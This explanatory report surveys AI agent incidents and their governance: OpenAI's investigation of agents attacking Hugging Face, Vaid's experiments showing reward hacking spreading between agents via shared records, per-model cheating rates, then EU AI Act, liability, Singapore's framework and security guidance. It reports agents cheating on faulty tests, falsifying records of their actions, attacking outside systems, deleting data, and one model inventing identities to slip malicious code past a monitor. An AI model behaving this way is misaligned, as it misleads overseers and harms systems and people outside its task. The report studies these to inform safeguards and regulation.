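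In training, OpenAI is also rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken and teaching them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It also built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's released products. This is good evidence that customers' agents are less likely to attack outside systems, but these protections don't help when a company tests its models without them.

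### The terms for outside investigators

In late July, METR had called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wanted outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, and acknowledged that a full inquiry could take months.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was much smaller. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, talked to staff and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) points out that they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI and the company's own handling of the investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

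Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. Their report is strong evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack. It is much less useful on why OpenAI missed the warnings, for which the main source is still OpenAI.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also leaves out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how clearly OpenAI set the limits of the task, which made a large difference when Anthropic reran its own incidents. State investigators may learn more, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and others have asked it to preserve internal documents.

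### Does seeing one agent cheat make others cheat?

The incident cannot show how much the message board changed the agents' behaviour. Many of the agents that found the board had been given impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat, so they might have attacked something without it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied the question in 17 experiments with six models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Vaid counts 20,111 agents, treating each session that submitted work as a new agent in each round.

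Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code just to pass particular ones, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded.

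When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code. A program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

These figures alone do not establish cause and effect. In live teams, an agent saw a cheat only if a teammate had produced one, and some problems may be easier to cheat on. Later experiments avoided this difficulty by planting a record and changing one feature at a time. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

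| What changed | Cheating without the change | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, with no teammates' code to copy | 6% | 44% |
| One accepted cheat in the record | 44% | 96% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A warning from an honest agent in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |

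This design supports a causal claim because the compared sessions run the same model on the same problems under the same rule. Unlike two groups of people, the sessions don't have different histories that could explain the result. If the records differ in only one feature and the rates differ by more than chance would explain, that feature caused the difference. Vaid also wrote down the predictions and analysis methods before each experiment, which made it harder to pick out favourable results later.

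The experiments also show that the jump from 7 to 94 per cent has more than one cause. A sentence about how acceptance worked made many agents cheat even without an example. Seeing an accepted cheat roughly doubled the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna and raised it from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1, an older model that seldom cheated without an example.

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats, 59 cheated too. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that works, so deleting it from the record might help more than labelling it, though Vaid did not test this. Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent if it was recorded as accepted.

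### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent could see the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share at that later point was 12 per cent.

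Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This comparison is less controlled than the ones in the table, because Vaid planted only the first cheater and later exposure depended on what the agents did. But it fits the other results and suggests that a cheat can spread through a large group even if most agents never see the original.

These percentages are a poor guide to other settings, because GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 80 per cent of the agents and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Returning a wrong answer to satisfy such a test is also much less serious than attacking a company. The one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often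 than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the set-up.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

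### How much models differ when working alone

In December 2026 Gray Swan, the company behind the prompt injection competition, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes a measure of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

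| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the two Claude models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. A company can therefore greatly reduce cheating by choosing a different model.

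A low rate is less reassuring when a company runs many agents together. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at the same rate in a test with 1,200 agents, about ten of them would cheat. Those ten would not affect the others if each agent ran in isolation, but if the agents shared a record, the others could copy them. A rate measured one run at a time does not show how many would. Vaid did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, so nobody yet knows whether it would resist such examples, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, or follow them, as GPT-5.6 Luna did.

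## The EU AI Act: rules built on a system's intended purpose

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each chose their own safeguards for the agents in their tests. Companies that sell or use agents in Europe also have to follow the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Its strictest rules depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its supplier has in mind. These rules work well for a product with one job, such as a program that scores loan applications, but are harder to apply to an agent that does whatever its user asks.

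### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The definition mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and possible "adaptiveness after deployment", so it clearly includes agents. These traits help determine whether the Act covers a system, but the strictness of the rules depends mainly on the system's intended purpose.

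The Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an independent check under EU law, as many medical devices do. Others are high-risk because their intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit, education and policing. A listed system is exempt if it performs only minor or preparatory tasks, unless it profiles people. Most other systems are subject to few requirements beyond transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

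The Act's two main roles are the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. A system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine categories and matches each with the EU laws that apply. It classes an agent that screens CVs as high-risk, but not one that writes and deploys code, although the coding agent may be able to reach a company's live systems. The Act treats them differently because it protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights more than companies' records. But an agent's reach has little influence on its classification, even though reach determined how much harm was possible when a coding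 agent deleted PocketOS's database.

### Duties for high-risk systems

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment systems, the provider carries out this check itself. Other duties continue after the sale.

| Subject | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider identifies and reduces risks throughout the system's life, in its intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse |
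| Human oversight | The provider designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it; the deployer assigns competent people to do so |
| Monitoring after sale | The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs; the deployer also monitors it, and suspends it if risks appear |
| Serious incidents | The provider reports them to the authorities, normally within 15 days |
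| Substantial modification | The changed system needs a new conformity assessment |

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The inclusion of other AI systems is relevant to agents that take instructions from each other, as some did in the Hugging Face attack. The provider of a high-risk agent would have to plan for misuse that results from such interaction.

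The Act requires human oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Nannini and colleagues infer that an agent's provider must specify which actions need a person's confirmation and which the agent can take alone. The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Approval fatigue makes this awareness difficult to achieve through design alone.

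An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline shortens from 15 days to ten for a death and to two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The period starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors poorly can take months to report without missing the deadline. Even if the reporting rule had covered the false police tip, the 15 days would have started only when Anthropic discovered it, more than two months later.

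### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them because the technical standards that companies need were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, set the new dates.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
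| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most other rules, with powers to enforce them |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk products and safety components (originally 2 August 2027) |

The rules on monitoring and incident reports were not postponed. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems do not apply until the later dates, so the rules presumably have little practical effect before then.

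High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model. The July amendments do not settle whether giving an agent a new underlying language model counts as a significant design change. This matters because a better model can make the same permissions more dangerous, as AISI's test showed.

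### A scheduling agent shortlists job applicants

Suppose that in 2028 a vendor sells an office agent that reads email and manages calendars, and markets it for scheduling meetings. A personnel manager at one of its customers, with 200 job applications in the inbox, asks the agent to choose the ten best applicants and invite them to interviews. The agent ranks the CVs and sends the invitations without any change to its software or settings.

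Annex III lists the filtering of job applications. The exemption for minor tasks is unlikely to apply, because ranking people by their CVs is very probably profiling. A product sold for this purpose would therefore be high-risk. Whether the scheduling agent is high-risk depends on how the vendor described it.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines would give these results for the office agent.

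| How the vendor describes the agent | High-risk when sold? | Who has the provider's duties for shortlisting? |
|---|---|---|
| For scheduling only, with recruitment clearly excluded in all materials | No | The employer, if it has changed the agent's purpose |
| For any office task, with no exclusions | Yes | The vendor |
| Recruitment excluded in the terms, but an advertisement shows the agent sorting CVs | Yes | The vendor |

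The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that whoever uses a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot decides what it is for, and so may take on the provider's duties if that use is high-risk. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of intended purpose, which refers to the provider's intention, and with the draft guidelines, which would make the vendor responsible for the case in the table's second row.

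The guidelines give vendors a strong reason to exclude recruitment as a use. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, advises providers of agentic platforms to do so consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts. Nannini and colleagues think the provider should also enforce the exclusion in the software, since a written exclusion has little effect if the agent's tools make the excluded use easy. In this example, the agent could refuse to rank applicants, which would protect them better than a sentence in the terms, but it would have to recognise requests for a shortlist even when they were worded differently.

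#### Was anything modified?

The scheduling agent's software is the same, but its purpose may have changed. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it modifies a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This rule is separate from the one on substantial modifications, which are changes that the provider did not foresee in its conformity assessment and that affect compliance or alter the assessed purpose. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a substantial modification legally creates a new system that needs a new assessment. The change-of-purpose rule fits the scheduling agent better because the agent never had a conformity assessment.

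It is unclear how much use changes a system's purpose. If the employer writes a standing instruction to shortlist every batch of applications, it has probably given the agent a new purpose. A single request from a manager might instead be misuse. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further guidelines on substantial modification.

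If the employer counts as the new provider, it needs a risk management system, technical documents and a conformity assessment for an agent it did not build, running on a model it cannot inspect. The July amendments strengthen the employer's position by listing the help that the original provider must give, including technical documents, access for testing and information about known failure modes. The original provider can be fined for refusing, but it has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An exclusion that keeps the original provider out of the high-risk rules can therefore also leave the employer without the information it needs to comply with them.

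#### Who has to notice?

When an employer uses an agent to rank CVs even though the vendor excluded recruitment, possibly nobody is in a position to notice that the high-risk rules apply. If the vendor properly excluded recruitment, it has no duty under those rules to monitor how customers use the agent. The employer has duties only because it changed the agent's intended purpose, which the manager may not realise. An applicant who never hears that an AI ranked the CVs can hardly complain about it. European data protection law still restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, whatever the vendor calls its product, but enforcing it also depends on somebody discovering what happened.

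The problem gets worse if the manager asks the agent only to fill Thursday's six interview slots from the applications in the inbox. The manager has set a permitted goal, scheduling interviews, but there are 200 applicants, so the agent has to choose among them and uses its solution autonomy to rank the CVs. Neither the vendor nor the employer decided to use the agent for recruitment, so it is hard to identify anyone who changed its intended purpose. A careful vendor might have foreseen the request and tested for it, but the Act requires planning for foreseeable misuse only from providers of systems that are already high-risk.

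### Behaviour that drifts in use

An agent sold openly for recruitment avoids these problems, because its provider is known and must assess it before sale. But the agent in use may no longer match the one its provider assessed. Nannini and colleagues consider this the central regulatory tension for agents.

Choosing among documented tools, or adapting to what it reads within a session, does not count as a modification of the agent as long as the provider foresaw, tested and recorded such behaviour. If the model keeps training on data from its use, the changes may amount to a substantial modification unless the provider planned for them in the original assessment.

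Unplanned drift is much harder to classify. An agent may discover a new way to combine its tools, or its notes may change how it acts, as with the policy that Grok 4.7 wrote for itself in the vending simulation. A recruitment agent could note that a manager rejected three applicants from one university, then mark down everyone from there. The model would be the same and nobody would have released an update. EU product law treats a modification as an event, such as a software update, but this change would have no clear date, and nobody would have decided to make it.

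Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully go on the EU market if its drift cannot be traced, because its provider could not show that it still meets the requirements. In April 2026 they described this as the current legal position, but the July amendments have since postponed those requirements, so it is better read as a warning about December 2027. Instead of tracing drift, providers can limit it by fixing the list of tools and regularly clearing the agent's memory. This might reduce a recruitment agent's usefulness only slightly, unlike the shopkeeper's.

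For agents that keep a memory, the paper proposes saving copies of the tools, memory and rules at set intervals, comparing behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing the agent when the difference passes a threshold. The saved copies would help an investigator find out when the note about the university appeared. Setting the threshold is harder, because language models vary from run to run even without drift. According to the paper, researchers have not yet developed mature methods for evaluating agents, and the technical standards in preparation do not cover memory that builds up across sessions, tools that an agent finds for itself, or agents that delegate to other agents.

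### Knowledge split along the supply chain

Reed and colleagues examine the AI Act alongside British rules for online platforms and financial services, and data protection law. They argue that regulation holds organisations responsible because it assumes they know the risks of their activities and can control them. Agents weaken both assumptions, since an organisation using an agent cannot predict all its actions and may not be able to explain them afterwards.

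Other companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. In the office example, the model's developer knows its general weaknesses but not that anyone will use it to judge applicants. The vendor knows what the agent's tools do. The employer knows the job and the applicants, but may not know how the model tends to treat gaps in a CV. Suppliers may keep such information confidential or may not have discovered the weakness. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so no company would find them by examining its own part. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report, finds real supply chains far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles.

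Reed and colleagues also point out that companies have an incentive not to monitor their agents closely, because monitoring produces evidence that they knew about a problem, while a company that barely looks can plausibly claim ignorance. The scheduling vendor would have this reason not to study its logs, because it might find customers using its agent to shortlist applicants. Reed and colleagues criticise the AI Act in particular for encouraging box-ticking, since a regulator can verify that a test took place without judging whether it made anyone safer.

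They propose several remedies:

- Regulators could require companies to obtain information and audit rights from their suppliers. Britain's financial regulator already does this for outsourced IT, and suppliers responded by offering suitable contracts.
- Regulators could supervise the most important suppliers directly, as Britain can with companies whose failure would threaten its financial system.
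- Where the law requires reasonable care, an agent should perform at least as well as a person in the same situation.
- Oversight should happen while the agent is running, largely through other AI systems, with people able to suspend it.
- Companies should share much more information and design safeguards for their own uses, since regulators may not know enough to prescribe them.

The first two would help the employer most, because they could give it information that the vendor and the model's developer have. Microsoft sells AI agents and funds the research project behind the paper, but a call to regulate suppliers hardly favours the company. A court can easily understand the human standard, but that standard fits poorly with the paper's argument that agents are less predictable than employees. An employer accepts the risk that one recruiter behaves badly, but a fault in one agent can affect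 every applicant at every company that uses it. Automated supervision can also fail, as it did when Anthropic's monitor missed most of Mythos 5's attack.

The paper's data protection cases show that the law can assign responsibility without expecting anyone to predict what a system will do. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority held it responsible for the results because it had chosen to use the system. The employer in the example could expect the same response if its agent discriminated. The rejected applicants could then hold the employer responsible, but the decision would not show the employer how to prevent another case.

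### Do the existing rules already cover agents?

The European Commission thinks the Act's definitions are broad enough to cover agents without a separate category. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent usually contains a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks, and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply. Nannini and colleagues agree that agents meet every part of the definition of an AI system. They regard the lack of a separate category as deliberate, since a law tied to one technical design would soon be out of date.

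The duties on general-purpose models support this argument most strongly, because they apply whatever a customer does with the agent. Providers of models that pose systemic risks, broadly the most capable ones, must assess and reduce those risks, including risks from a model's autonomy and use of tools, and must track and report serious incidents. A model's autonomy and access to tools can also help to classify it as posing systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

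The EU is also adapting the Act in smaller ways. The Commission's transparency guidelines cover agents as well as chatbots (European Commission, 2026). Enzai, which sells compliance software, reports that under the draft guidelines several agents working towards one high-risk decision count as a single system, so a company could not avoid the rules by dividing the task among them. The July amendments add the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of what conformity assessors are qualified to check, and they don't define it. They also give the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so one regulator can examine both the system and the model. An employer that uses such a system normally remains under its national authority.

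The Commission is right that the Act covers agents, and neither Reed nor Nannini and their colleagues dispute this. They object that some duties may fall on a company that lacks the knowledge to fulfil them, or on no one. The duties on models do not solve this problem, because systemic risks are large-scale, and a model's developer can manage them well without learning that an employer's agent ranks applicants unfairly. Continuous monitoring would help, but the Act requires it only for high-risk systems. The existing rules therefore suit an agent sold for a known high-risk job much better than a general agent whose users keep finding new jobs for it. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

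For an agent that is not high-risk, no EU law requires its maker to show before sale that its normal operation is safe. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the EU's general product safety rules probably do not cover agents sold purely as software. The Cyber Resilience Act does cover such software, but it deals with security against attackers.

### Liability for software that changes after sale

A person harmed by such an agent may still be able to claim compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies through national laws to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not negligent. The directive expressly includes software, whether or not it is part of a physical device.

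When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider any ability it has to keep learning or gain new features after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability because an agent's drift is hard to classify under the AI Act. The injured person does not have to show when the agent's behaviour changed or whether anyone intended the change.

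Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A vendor that runs its agent on its own servers and replaces the underlying model would therefore be liable for defects the new model introduced. If another company substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others, that company takes on the manufacturer's liability. A substantial modification, including one that results from continuous learning, also restarts the normally ten-year period for bringing claims.

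In most cases a manufacturer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. It may be important for agents, because a manufacturer could argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. That argument weakens as companies publish incidents, because a manufacturer can hardly call deleted files or misused credentials undiscoverable after so many reports of them. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

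Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and the loss of property or data not used for professional purposes. Someone whose home assistant deletes the family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them. PocketOS could not have claimed for its bookings, and an applicant whom the office agent wrongly rejected would have to rely on discrimination and data protection law.

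## Singapore's framework and other rules written for agents

The EU AI Act covers agents, but its strictest rules depend on a system's intended purpose. Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents, and it starts from what an agent can do. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, announced the guidance in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the guidance, titled *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It has since reached version 1.5, which takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies.

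Companies do not have to follow the framework, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework applies to agents a company buys as well as those it builds.

In the European example of the scheduling agent that ranked job applicants, the vendor's description of its product mattered a great deal. An employer following Singapore's framework would assess the same agent before using it, considering its ability to read personal data and write to outsiders, regardless of how it was advertised. However, an employer that skipped the assessment would not break any rule.

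This may change for the riskiest uses. In October 2026 the government was studying stronger safeguards for them (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). Existing guidelines apply in the meantime (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026).

### What Singapore asks of organisations

| Part of the framework | What IMDA recommends |
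|---|---|
| Assess and limit the risks | Choose suitable tasks, restrict the agent's tools, data and autonomy, and give it an identity |
| Make people accountable | Divide responsibilities within the company and with suppliers, and require approval for important actions |
| Use technical controls | Build limits into the software, test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards |
| Help users act responsibly | Tell them what the agent can do and whom to contact if it fails, and train staff who work with it |

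The risk assessment covers how much harm an error could do and how likely one is. Potential harm rises if the agent can change data as well as read it, or if its actions are hard to reverse. Errors become more likely as the agent gets more autonomy, harder tasks and more exposure to untrusted material. IMDA adds that some tasks are better left to ordinary software with fixed steps.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a business software company, turned such an assessment into limits on the agent that replaced its IT support system. The company first scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60 per cent of requests alone, including password resets. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer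 approves the repair. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

Dayos considers every action in the automated group reversible, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. However, the group includes access requests. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake but cannot undo what somebody read or copied before the next review, so reversibility also depends on how people used the access.

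IMDA prefers software that makes an action impossible over an instruction not to take it. For example, a company can remove a tool instead of telling the agent never to use it. Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 support this preference, since a reminder of the rules lost much of its effect within three turns. IMDA accepts that some risks, such as harmful content, are too varied for fixed rules. It recommends extra monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

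#### Responsibility and approval

IMDA wants organisations to decide who is responsible for what before an agent starts work. It suggests that senior managers define the permitted uses, product teams build, test and monitor the agent, security teams look for weaknesses, and users report problems. The accounting firm PwC Singapore uses agents to draft reports. Each use has an owner who remains accountable for it, and specialists must approve the text before anybody relies on it.

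A company that buys an agent should settle security and data protection in the contract. It should also ask whether the supplier records the agent's actions and can limit the agent's credentials. If not, IMDA suggests finding another product or keeping sensitive data away from this one. A small company may have little power to negotiate, but it can do either of these.

An agent should need a person's approval for actions that are irreversible, high-stakes or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice the normal length. Users may add their own conditions, like a spending limit. Each approval request should be short and state the risk clearly. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should block it.

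IMDA recommends detecting approval fatigue by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. These figures are ambiguous because reviewers who approve nearly everything may be fatigued or may be seeing mostly harmless requests. A better test would be to occasionally insert a dangerous request that never runs, as Anthropic did in its experiment, because the correct answer is known.

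Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, combines user approval with automatic checks. It can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or run commands. A user can approve a type of command permanently, which reduces prompts but can also create the broad permissions that many Claude Code users set up. CodeBuddy therefore requires approval again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved similar ones.

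#### Testing before launch

IMDA advises companies to test whether an agent completes its task, follows company policy, uses the right tools in the right order and copes with errors. It also recommends repeating the tests, examining whole runs and testing agents together if they will work together. Test conditions should resemble real use, but IMDA warns against giving an agent premature access to tools that affect the real world, a risk illustrated by the false murder tip.

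A trial by Google and Singaporean government agencies shows the value of examining every step an agent takes. The trial tested whether an agent helping people apply for social assistance would leave out irrelevant personal details. In a significant number of cases, the agent included them. Its written reasoning suggested that it sometimes classed the details as relevant and sometimes worked on the assumption that it had to pass on everything it had received. The testers could use this reasoning to write more specific instructions, although such reasoning does not always accurately explain why a model acted.

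In October 2026, IMDA published a starter kit for testing agents. The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026). AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms. Accreditation could help buyers who cannot judge a test themselves, provided the tests resemble how those buyers will use the agent.

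### Giving an agent its own identity

Companies give each employee an account with permissions that limit what they can do on company systems. IMDA wants companies to do the same for agents. Each agent should have a unique identity that other systems can verify, linked to a user, a department or a supervising agent. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person. A central register of all agents would help the company find and remove those it no longer needs.

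Permissions should be narrow, temporary and non-transferable, and users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. The last condition would not have protected PocketOS, because its founder was entitled to delete the database. Giving the agent its own identity could have helped, but only if that had also kept it from using the founder's token.

Existing login systems are poorly suited to agents. IMDA notes that they are usually designed for one individual with fixed permissions, whereas an agent may serve several people with different permissions or create other agents to do part of its work. An agent's permissions may also need to change during a task, as in the proposal to restrict a mail assistant once it opens a stranger's email.

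An agent that works across company boundaries also needs other companies to recognise its identity, which is difficult without shared standards. The United States has begun an initiative to develop standards for agents, and China has drafted its own. Singapore is working on standards with industry, regulators and international partners, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), which reports a parliamentary debate on national infrastructure for digital identity.

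### From an agent's capabilities to its safeguards

IMDA's framework describes many kinds of risk but leaves each company to work out which ones apply to its agent. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) offers a more systematic method, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which divides an agent's capabilities into 13 types, such as running code, making payments and managing files. Khoo, Foo and Lee consider capabilities a better basis for rules than tools, because many tools overlap in function and a single tool can have many uses.

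A developer lists the agent's capabilities and looks up the associated risks in a draft register of 46. The register also covers risks from an agent's components, such as its memory, and from the design of the whole system. The developer scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. If both scores reach the organisation's chosen thresholds, the risk requires safeguards.

Suppose a company wants to give an agent write access to its production database. The main capability is managing files and data, which leads to four risks.

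| Risk | Main safeguards in the register |
|---|---|
| The agent overwrites or deletes data | Give write access only if strictly necessary; require human approval for destructive changes; make deletions recoverable |
| It overloads the database | Limit how often it can use the database; check its queries for efficiency |
| It exposes sensitive data | Withhold such data unless the agent strictly needs them |
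| It follows instructions hidden in a file | Scan files from outside before the agent can use them |

Khoo and colleagues score the risk of deletion for a hypothetical coding agent that releases apps only to a staging environment. They give it 3 for impact and, citing the Replit incident, 4 for likelihood. The company in the example sets its threshold at 3 for both, so the agent needs safeguards. The impact would presumably be higher on a production database.

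The register makes recoverable deletion a fundamental requirement. It puts restricted write access and human approval one level lower, where developers can adapt them to their circumstances. This order makes sense given that PocketOS recovered its data using separate backups.

The method depends on knowing what the agent can do, and PocketOS did not know what its agent could do. A developer filling in the form would probably have listed only access to the staging database, because the agent was supposed to work there. The register includes excessive permissions and privilege escalation, and one of its safeguards is to give each agent its own credentials. But PocketOS would have had to find the stray token before it could describe the agent's capabilities correctly.

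Setting separate thresholds for impact and likelihood can also leave rare disasters without safeguards. If both thresholds are 3, a risk that scores 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood needs no safeguards. Multiplying the scores would rank that risk (10) above one that just meets both thresholds (9). Companies should judge likelihood over a year of runs rather than a single run.

### Advice from security agencies

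On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and the US National Security Agency published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* jointly with agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance focuses on critical infrastructure and defence, where a failed agent could disrupt much more than one company. TechInformed lists the guidance's five categories of risk, and earlier incidents provide an example of each.

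| Category | A possible example |
|---|---|
| Privilege | PocketOS's agent used a token with more power than the founder realised |
| Design and configuration | Anthropic's security tests gave agents internet access by mistake |
| Behaviour | Mythos 5 invented identities to get malicious code approved |
| Structural | OpenAI's agents spread a discovered weakness through a shared message board |
| Accountability | Some of those agents falsified records of their actions |

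The categories overlap. For example, the deletion at PocketOS was also a configuration failure, because the same command removed the backups. The list is therefore more useful for checking whether a company has overlooked something than for counting incidents by cause.

The agencies want companies to include agents in the security rules they already apply to employees and other software, according to Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security*. This is practical for a company with good controls, but rules designed for software with fixed steps may not cover an agent that looks for another credential when the first one fails.

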